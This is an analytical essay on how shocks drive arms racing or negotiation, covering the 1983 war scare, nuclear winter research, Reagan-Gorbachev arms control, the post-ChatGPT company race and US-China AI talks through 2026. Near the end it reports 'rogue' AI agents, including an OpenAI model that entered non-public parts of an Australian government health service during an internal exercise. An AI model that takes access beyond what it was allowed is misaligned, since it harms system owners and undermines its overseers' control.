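In 1983, while DARPA was citing Japan to win money for computer research, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union reached their lowest point since the Cuban missile crisis. President Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme, a Soviet fighter shot down an airliner, and NATO held an exercise that some historians believe almost caused a nuclear war. Scientists warned that such a war could freeze much of the world. Yet by January 1984 Reagan was calling for talks, and in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles.

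### The events of 1983

On 23 March Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles in flight. He guessed in his diary that it might take twenty years or more. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that officials in the Soviet bloc feared SDI would complete an American first-strike force, in which accurate new missiles would destroy most Soviet missiles before launch and the shield would stop the rest.

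The United States was also preparing to put medium-range missiles in Western Europe that autumn. Soviet officials claimed that one of them, the Pershing II, could reach Moscow, and The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* puts its flight time at five to six minutes.

On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, privately told the East Germans that everything had pointed to a spy plane.

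On 26 September the Soviet Union's year-old satellite warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Soviet leaders would have had at most 25 minutes to respond to a real attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided it was a false alarm, and the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted his judgement.

From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised authorising and ordering the use of nuclear weapons. In the script, the Soviet army invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO responded with a few nuclear strikes and then an all-out attack. Able Archer ended a larger series of exercises, for which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

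On 20 November American television showed *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas. Three days later, as the first American missiles arrived in West Germany, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range weapons. On 23 December the journal *Science* published the first detailed paper on nuclear winter.

### What the nuclear winter paper claimed

Earlier research on the global effects of nuclear war had focused on fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to smoke. Their work led another team to add smoke to a study already under way, according to a government article published by the National Security Archive.

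Nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the fires would produce large amounts of black soot. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the smoke higher. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. The ground below receives less sunlight and cools.

*Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues, 1983) estimated that smoke and dust from a war of several thousand megatons would circle the earth within two weeks. Average light could fall to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. The paper also found that a much smaller war, with about 100 megatons exploded over large cities, could keep land temperatures below freezing for months.

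In that smaller war, the smoke's average optical depth, a measure of how strongly it blocks light, would stay above 2 for weeks. At a depth of 2, about 14 per cent (e⁻²) of direct sunlight from overhead passes through, though some scattered light would also reach the ground.

The nuclear winter researchers presented their results at a conference on 31 October, shortly after American troops invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical account, reports a suggestion that the invasion helped the publicity, because the military restricted coverage and reporters needed something else to write about. The alarm came from weapons scientists as well as critics of nuclear weapons. A 1983 study at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the continents could cool by as much as 30°C, according to a National Security Archive article republished by Portside.

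The first estimates were too high, at least for cooling. Turco's team had used a model of a single column of air, which left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model showing much milder cooling, nicknamed "nuclear autumn". They still thought this cooling could badly damage harvests. Ross (2025) concludes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the large studies of the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions but supported the general warning.

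### What later research has found

Researchers now usually start from an assumed amount of soot in the stratosphere. According to Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, 5 million tonnes, roughly what some expect from a war between India and Pakistan, would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12 per cent in the first year. They estimate that with 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia, famine would kill about 6 billion people. This estimate assumes that all international food trade stops, but that people eat much of the grain now fed to animals.

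Countries outside the fighting would suffer too. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation of a small nuclear war in Eastern Europe in which the United States cools by about 4°C in the first year and the effects on climate last about six years. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals.

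The biggest dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) contrasts Xia's estimates of billions of deaths with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot and milder effects. Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He suspects the laboratories' interests affect their judgement, but the early Livermore estimate suggests those interests don't always determine the result.

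The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, left the question open. It found that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about what would burn in a modern city, how much soot that would produce and how high the smoke would rise. It also noted that plausible wars are now much smaller than those in many earlier studies, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads instead of tens of thousands.

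### Did Able Archer almost cause a war?

The main official case that the 1983 war scare was real comes from a secret review completed in 1990 by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers to the White House. The board drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, and concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the review after a twelve-year campaign for its release.

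Soviet forces had behaved unusually during the exercise. They moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to combat units and made more than 36 intelligence flights. From 4 to 10 November they suspended all other flights, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the higher alert but advised against raising the American alert to match. The board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Later releases include Perroots's memorandum about the episode, according to a press report posted by the National Security Archive.

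The exercise had some new features that could have worried Soviet observers. American crews taxied aircraft carrying realistic dummy warheads out of their hangars, and staff practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. A few people on the radio mistakenly called bomber flights nuclear "strikes".

Miles argues that the exercise did not frighten Soviet leaders. He points out that much of the evidence comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky remembered a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November suggesting that an American attack might be coming. Nobody has found the telegram, and KGB officers who were in Washington at the time did not recall it.

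The two sides also disagree about RYaN, a KGB project to detect preparations for a surprise attack. Its warning signs included full car parks at government offices, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. The advisory board thought RYaN had increased Soviet fears. Miles found in East German records that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and that the KGB and its allies did not finish the list of 292 warning signs until 1986. A month before Able Archer, Kryuchkov said that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

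Soviet and allied officers knew Able Archer well, since NATO held it every year. East German analysts described the script beforehand, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers also monitored NATO's system for releasing nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after the exercise covered only domestic matters.

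The best evidence on either side may be the timing of the Soviet alert. Miles says it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons. A government that feared a real attack would hardly have relaxed then. The advisory board's account supports this argument less well, because it says most Soviet flights remained suspended for another day.

Miles's argument from the September false alarm is weaker. He argues that officers who expected an attack would have questioned Petrov's decision. But by Petrov's later account, the system showed only five missiles, and he thought a real attack would involve many more. Even a very frightened officer could have concluded that the alarm was false.

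The advisory board had access to American intelligence files, but these are better evidence of what Soviet forces did than of why they did it. Miles has more evidence from the Soviet side, although the KGB's archives remain closed and retired Soviet officers had reasons to deny that they had panicked. Some Soviet units probably saw the exercise as a possible danger, but Soviet leaders do not seem to have expected an attack or considered striking first.

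Soviet leaders were still afraid of war. In June 1983 Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the 1963 test ban, that war might come "through miscalculation", a danger he called the two countries' "common foe". Two years earlier he had said privately that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

### What changed Reagan's mind?

Reagan saw *The Day After* before its broadcast and wrote in his diary on 10 October that it had left him "greatly depressed". At about this time, officials also briefed him on American plans for nuclear war. According to The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*, they told him that even a war the United States could win would kill at least 60 million people.

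On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack them. He and George Shultz, the secretary of state, planned to form a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan was still hostile to the Soviet system. In the same entry he wrote that he did not want to be "soft" on the Soviets, and wondered what they had that anyone would want.

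On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a televised speech calling for dialogue with the Soviet Union and said that both countries had an interest in avoiding war. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and discovering how much they had in common. He also said that the United States was in its strongest position in years, which allowed it to negotiate.

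The Able Archer exercise probably had little to do with this speech. The president's daily intelligence briefings did not mention the exercise while it was under way, and American analysts were slow to notice the Soviet response. When Reagan read a CIA memorandum about the Soviet alerts in June 1984, he was surprised and called the events "really scary", which suggests he had not known the details in November. But the memorandum may have strengthened a view he already held. In a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, apparently also from 1984, he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us" and that he wanted to discuss it face to face.

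### Did the turn come before Gorbachev?

In her 1997 book *The Reagan Reversal*, the political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan changed course by January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. If so, Gorbachev's reforms cannot have caused the change. Fischer attributes it to the film *The Day After*, the briefing on war plans and Able Archer.

The order of events supports her on the main point. In July 1984 the two governments agreed to add fax machines to the hotline, and in January 1985 Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, still the Soviet foreign minister, agreed to begin new arms talks. Both agreements came before Gorbachev became leader in March 1985.

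Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, so "reversal" is too strong a word for his turn to arms control. In 1981 he offered to cancel the new missiles for Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own medium-range ones, though critics of this "zero option" suspected that some officials supported it because they expected Moscow to refuse. In the March 1983 speech in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he also spoke of eliminating nuclear weapons one day. The events of late 1983 seem to have changed how urgently Reagan wanted talks and how he understood Soviet fears more than they changed his goals.

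Some people credit American strength instead. Reagan himself said that his military build-up made it safe to negotiate, and the Soviet Union returned to the talks after failing to stop the missile deployments. Strength may explain why he felt able to talk, but not why he began to worry that the Soviets were afraid. He also had a political reason to sound more peaceful, since he was running for re-election in 1984 and many voters were anxious about nuclear war.

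Gorbachev played a much larger role in what followed. In November 1985 he and Reagan met in Geneva and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". At Reykjavik, in October 1986, they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons, but the meeting failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to negotiate separately over medium-range missiles, and ten months later he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

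The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union also accepted inspections on its own territory, which Khrushchev had resisted. Andropov had wanted better relations too, but nothing suggests that he would have accepted terms like these.

Fischer is therefore right that the American turn towards dialogue came first, but the treaty also required a Soviet leader willing to give up more missiles than the United States and to stop making the agreement depend on SDI.

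### Did nuclear winter influence either government?

Robock and colleagues write that the prospect of nuclear winter helped persuade Reagan and Gorbachev to end the arms race. Some direct evidence supports this. Reagan told an interviewer in 1985 that scientists were warning that nuclear war could wipe out the earth as people knew it. In 2000 Gorbachev recalled that Soviet and American research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

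This evidence does not show how much the research mattered. Gorbachev was speaking long afterwards, and politicians often like to say they listened to scientists. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, a declassified assessment from December 1984, described Soviet leaders' private views as "not known". According to the National Security Archive, Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", which does not suggest strong conviction. His diary shows that he was already worried before the scientists announced their results.

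The research also did not clearly support arms control. Sagan (1983), who co-wrote the paper, argued that countries should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their current size, so that no war could cause a climatic catastrophe. But in 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for SDI. The INF Treaty left tens of thousands of warheads in place, far more than Sagan's proposal would have allowed. Nuclear winter probably gave both leaders another reason to cut weapons, but there is little sign that it determined what they agreed to.

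### Scoring the case

The case reaches level 2 of negotiation with the hotline agreement of July 1984. The Geneva statement, which came almost exactly two years after Able Archer, is also level 2. The INF Treaty reaches level 3 but falls well outside the window. The case also counts as racing, because the United States deployed its missiles in Europe and increased spending on SDI as the talks began.

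The shocks of 1983 were of both kinds. SDI was a capability shock to the Soviet Union, though the capability did not yet exist, and it later became the main obstacle at Reykjavik. The film and the nuclear winter paper showed a shared danger. In his diary, Reagan connected the film with his fear of nuclear war, which is some evidence for the first feature.

Reagan's intelligence analysts disagreed about whether the Soviets were really afraid, and he decided to reassure them anyway. In effect, he used Richard Perle's argument for arming when in doubt as an argument for reassurance, which would do little harm if the Soviets were not afraid and might prevent a war if they were. Uncertainty may have led to reassurance rather than racing in this case because it was about Soviet fear and not Soviet strength.

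Alarm created domestic rewards for both racing and negotiation. Weapons laboratories and military contractors gained from the build-up, while the peace movement and the coming election gave Reagan reasons to negotiate. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether domestic rewards lead to racing, though it shows that they can also favour negotiation when voters fear the weapons themselves.

The hotline upgrade and the INF Treaty were both based on earlier proposals. In May 1983, before most of the year's alarms, Reagan had suggested improving the hotline, and the zero option was six years old when it became the basis of the INF Treaty. American and Soviet scientists also arranged joint monitoring of nuclear tests in 1986. Like the ban on weapons in orbit, the missile proposal succeeded only after one government stopped tying it to a larger dispute.

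## ChatGPT's release, company racing and government safety talks, 2022–2024

OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot could answer questions, write essays and produce computer code, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023. In the 1980s the United States had both raced against the Soviet Union and negotiated with it. After ChatGPT's release, companies did most of the racing while governments held most of the safety talks, although the United States had begun restricting China's supply of AI chips before the release.

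### The companies' race

Google had the most to lose. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT was based, and it had a similar language model that it had not turned into a public product. In December its management declared a "code red", according to a *New York Times* report by Grant and Metz. A later *Times* report, reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, attributes the phrase to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Pichai has said that he did not use the phrase himself, but Fortune (2023) points out that he did not deny the alarm. Google soon planned more than 20 new products for 2023.

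Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019 and announced a further $10 billion deal in January 2023. On 7 February it presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) reports that Google had about 93 per cent of the search market and Bing about 3 per cent. Microsoft therefore had a lot to gain from disrupting the market and little to lose. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told reporters that "the race starts today", according to Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*.

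The day before, Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, under pressure from ChatGPT's popularity (Fortune, 2023). Bard made a factual mistake in a promotional video, and Google lost more than $100 billion in market value.

Pichai later said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later, because its product "still had a lot of issues". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes this remark and lists some of the problems that followed, including search summaries with advice to eat glue and rocks. If Pichai is right, the race shortened Google's preparation by only a few months. He had a reason to suggest that Google was never far behind, but little reason to admit that it released an unfinished product.

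New laboratories also joined the race in 2023, including Mistral in France, DeepSeek in China and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States. However, worldwide corporate investment in AI did not pass its 2021 record of $360 billion until 2025, according to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises figures from Stanford University's AI Index. Investment was $253 billion in 2024, then more than doubled to $581.7 billion in 2025.

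Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, responded much faster. An earlier edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index put private investment in it at $25.2 billion in 2023, about eight times the 2022 figure. American companies attracted most of this money, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that they still receive more than Chinese and European companies combined. But private investment figures probably understate Chinese spending, since state-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

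### From open letters to Bletchley

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no major laboratory paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

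In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. All three companies kept building larger models. The signatories may still have been sincere, because a company that stops alone gives up its market without stopping its rivals.

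Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He included China, despite objections within his own party. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, among them the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to identify the risks. The declaration did not oblige anyone to limit or delay a model.

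Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect such institutes in a network, and sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. But when the network first met, in San Francisco that November, the American hosts did not invite China.

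### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022, 54 days before ChatGPT came out, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The controls therefore count as racing in the sense used here, but ChatGPT cannot have caused them.

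The first rules covered a chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with a version of its A100 chip for China that computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange threshold and based the limits on computing power alone, which stopped these sales. Two months earlier Biden had ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI.

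ChatGPT may have made officials more determined to tighten the rules, because it showed what large numbers of these chips could do. But Nvidia's workaround would have given them a reason to act anyway.

### Why Geneva disappointed

Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, agreed to government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. In the preceding month, the United States had tightened its chip controls and signed a declaration with China at Bletchley. The two governments already described the talks differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders wanted to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve safety. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) mentioned neither risks nor safety, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington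 think tank, also judged the Chinese statement vaguer.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. They produced no decisions or joint statement, which China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) says was expected. Four people who attended told the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese side treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls.

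The usual explanation is that the two delegations had different expertise and goals. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give a similar account.

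The official record fits this explanation only partly. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) lists Chinese officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator as well as diplomats. The list does not show how much these officials knew or whether they spoke, and a diplomat, Yang Tao, led the delegation. But the American leaders came from the National Security Council and the State Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames generalists on both sides, which seems to fit the evidence better.

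Different aims probably mattered more than different expertise. Even if China had sent a team of engineers, they would probably still have had instructions to complain about chips. Sullivan told the *Los Angeles Times* that Chinese officials naturally regard an American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap", and the chip controls gave them good reason to. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese observers also think the United States seeks negotiations when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

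The two sides also disagreed about the danger of AI. Sullivan thought Chinese leaders were less interested in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) and so saw losing control of it as a remote problem. Daniel Remler, a State Department official who was in Geneva, doubts that China was uninterested or unaware of the risks.

Most of these accounts come from Americans, who had reason to blame the other side. But the Chinese government's own summary, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), confirms that its officials objected to American "restrictions and repression" and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI but did not say publicly what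 they meant.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary contained a similar statement, Dawn reported. The leaders also called for care in developing military AI but specified no limits.

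In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. When a reporter noted that China had recently refused to sign a similar statement in Seoul, Sullivan declined to explain why its position had changed.

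MacCarthy and Schonander argue that both governments already wanted to keep people in control, so they only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. In 2026 Asia Society still described the statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

### The turn of 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and immediately revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. His party had promised this the previous summer, before DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a model that came close to the best American ones. The DeepSeek shock therefore cannot explain the whole change of policy.

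At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused. In July the White House published its AI plan under the title *Winning the Race*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) attributed such policies to a fear that American economic and military dominance "will evaporate" if China gains a decisive advantage. It also noted that Trump's use of tariffs and technology controls resembled Biden's, so the racing was not new.

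Sullivan says he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue with China, but they showed little interest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that official talks lapsed while experts kept meeting unofficially, and that new alarms about AI in 2026 led American officials to plan an incident line.

### Did the diplomacy restrain anyone?

Supporters of the talks can point to the Lima statement and the testing of new models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate their models. China has also begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for these risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered the results similar to his company's.

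But the American institute's agreements are voluntary, and it has no power to stop a release. The Chinese research may have resulted more from better models and scientists' own concerns than from one unsuccessful meeting in Geneva. No laboratory is known to have cancelled or delayed a model because of the talks between the two governments. The United States tightened its chip controls again in December 2024.

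The diplomacy therefore did almost nothing to slow AI development. The Lima statement is not binding, but it may still help preserve existing restraint, as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit probably did.

### Scoring the case

The case reaches level 2 of negotiation, first at Bletchley and then at Lima, two weeks before the two-year window closed. It also counts as racing because of the October 2023 export controls, although that policy began before ChatGPT's release.

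ChatGPT showed Google what a competitor could do, and Google raced. Western governments saw an American product, but within months they also heard scientists warn of a danger to everyone, and they organised talks. This fits the first feature well. But companies also had fewer ways to cooperate than governments did, since an agreement among competitors to delay their products could break competition law, while governments gave up little by signing a declaration. China's government had reason to see both an American lead and a shared danger, which may help explain its suspicion in Geneva.

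Google raced because it could see that its rival was close and that a small lead might decide who controlled search. Ambiguous intelligence does not explain the companies' race, since Google's engineers could try ChatGPT the day it came out and understood the technology as well as anyone. Uncertainty about China's intentions may have influenced the chip controls, but officials wanted a large lead whatever those intentions were.

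Companies had enormous financial reasons to race, which supports the third feature. The chip controls are weaker evidence for it, because the American government imposed them even though they cost Nvidia sales. But being tough on China was popular in both parties, so politicians could still benefit from the controls.

The demand for a six-month pause lacked the fourth feature, a ready proposal, because it included no plan for checking who had paused. Neither side is known to have brought a draft agreement to Geneva. Human control of nuclear weapons was much closer to a ready proposal, because the United States, Britain and France had already adopted the principle in 2022 and it required no inspections or chips.

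## Claude Mythos, Kimi K3 and the rogue agents of 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments faced three different AI shocks within a few months. In April the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found software flaws that left both countries open to attack. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. From July on, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) caused a series of incidents by doing things their developers had not intended.

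Donald Trump and Xi Jinping led the United States and China throughout 2026, so of the eight cases, this year comes closest to a controlled comparison. The comparison is still rough because the shocks overlapped and the two leaders had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss as well as AI when they met in May, September and November.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 7 April Anthropic said it would not release Mythos to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their systems against the attacks such a model made possible. By July this programme, Project Glasswing, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

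Flaws in widely used software endanger both the United States and China, because a criminal who learns of one can attack a bank in either country. But Mythos was American, and American companies could use it to repair their systems while Chinese companies could not. Officials in Beijing therefore had reason to worry about the United States as well as criminals.

MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for efforts to restart official talks, which had lapsed after Trump returned to office. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on good practice, to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

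An example with invented numbers shows why the United States might want China's help with this danger. Suppose each country has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of letting a dangerous model fall into criminal hands. The chance that at least one does is then 19 per cent. If only the United States improves its security and cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the combined risk is still about 11 per cent. If China does the same, the combined risk falls to about 2 per cent. The United States would therefore gain from better Chinese security even if it expected nothing else from China.

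The US government also responded to the danger by restricting access. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

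It is hard to say whether the June order was an act of racing. It denied a technology to China, but it also restricted other foreign users, and a government worried only about criminals might have done the same. The order shows that a shared danger can lead a government to restrict a technology as well as to talk about it.

American experts disagreed about what the talks should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was too ambitious. They wanted specialists to compare methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its precautions conditional on a concession from the other. They also wanted to keep export controls out of the talks, because they considered cooperation on AI risks a separate matter.

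### Kimi K3 and the accusation of copying

Share prices fell after Kimi K3 came out, and commentators compared the release to Sputnik. American officials accused Kimi K3's developer of distillation and threatened sanctions. Distillation means asking a stronger model many questions and training another model on the answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

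The accusation affects what the release revealed about China. If Kimi K3 owed most of its ability to an American model, Chinese developers were further behind than they seemed and might struggle to overtake the model they had copied. If they had developed most of that ability themselves, the American lead was small. Anyone could test the model's performance, but that alone would not show how it was trained. Doubts about Sputnik had concerned the rocket's usefulness as a weapon, not who had developed it.

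The United States could justify tighter controls either way, to stop the copying if the model was a copy or to slow a close rival if it was original. This resembles the air force's argument about hidden Soviet missiles, but it is more reasonable because both possibilities could call for a response. They might not call for the same one, though, since chip controls do little to stop a company from copying a model's answers.

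Many Chinese models also raise a safety problem, regardless of which country is ahead. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of them are open source, so anyone can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge, and nobody has worked out how to keep safeguards in place after that. But they warn that China would see American pressure to fix this as an attempt to hold back its industry. The United States does not restrict its own open models either, and the Trump administration's 2025 plan encouraged them.

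### Who gained from alarm over Chinese AI

Kimi K3 gave supporters of stricter export controls a new argument, but they were already pressing their case. On 14 July, two days before Kimi K3's release, MacCarthy and Schonander reported that members of Congress were seeking tough new limits on chip sales to China and on the use of American technology in data centres in other countries. People had also used the rockets and missiles of the 1950s to promote policies they already wanted.

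American AI companies could also benefit from accusing a Chinese competitor of copying their models. The accusation gives them a good reason to ask the government for protection and makes the competitor's success look less impressive. They may well have been right about the copying, so their interest in the accusation is a reason to check the evidence carefully rather than reject it.

Fear of losing to China also helps opponents of regulation. Trump has described defeating China as his chief concern in AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Companies that wanted fewer rules therefore had an ally in the president, at least while he believed rules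 would slow them down.

ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that some people in the American technology sector had called for slower development because they worried about controlling AI, and that both Trump and Xi rejected the idea. Chipmakers also had mixed interests, since each new restriction could cost them sales in China.

### The rogue agents and the September agreement

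The rogue agents were a danger that either country could create by accident. For example, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nobody in the United States had decided to break into an Australian system, but Australian officials who noticed the intrusion could not have known that at first, and the same mistake would be more dangerous between two rivals.

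Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that the talks covered trade and AI. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that officials discussed a channel for AI concerns. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The first exchange was therefore between economic officials who were also bargaining over tariffs, nearly the opposite of what MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended.

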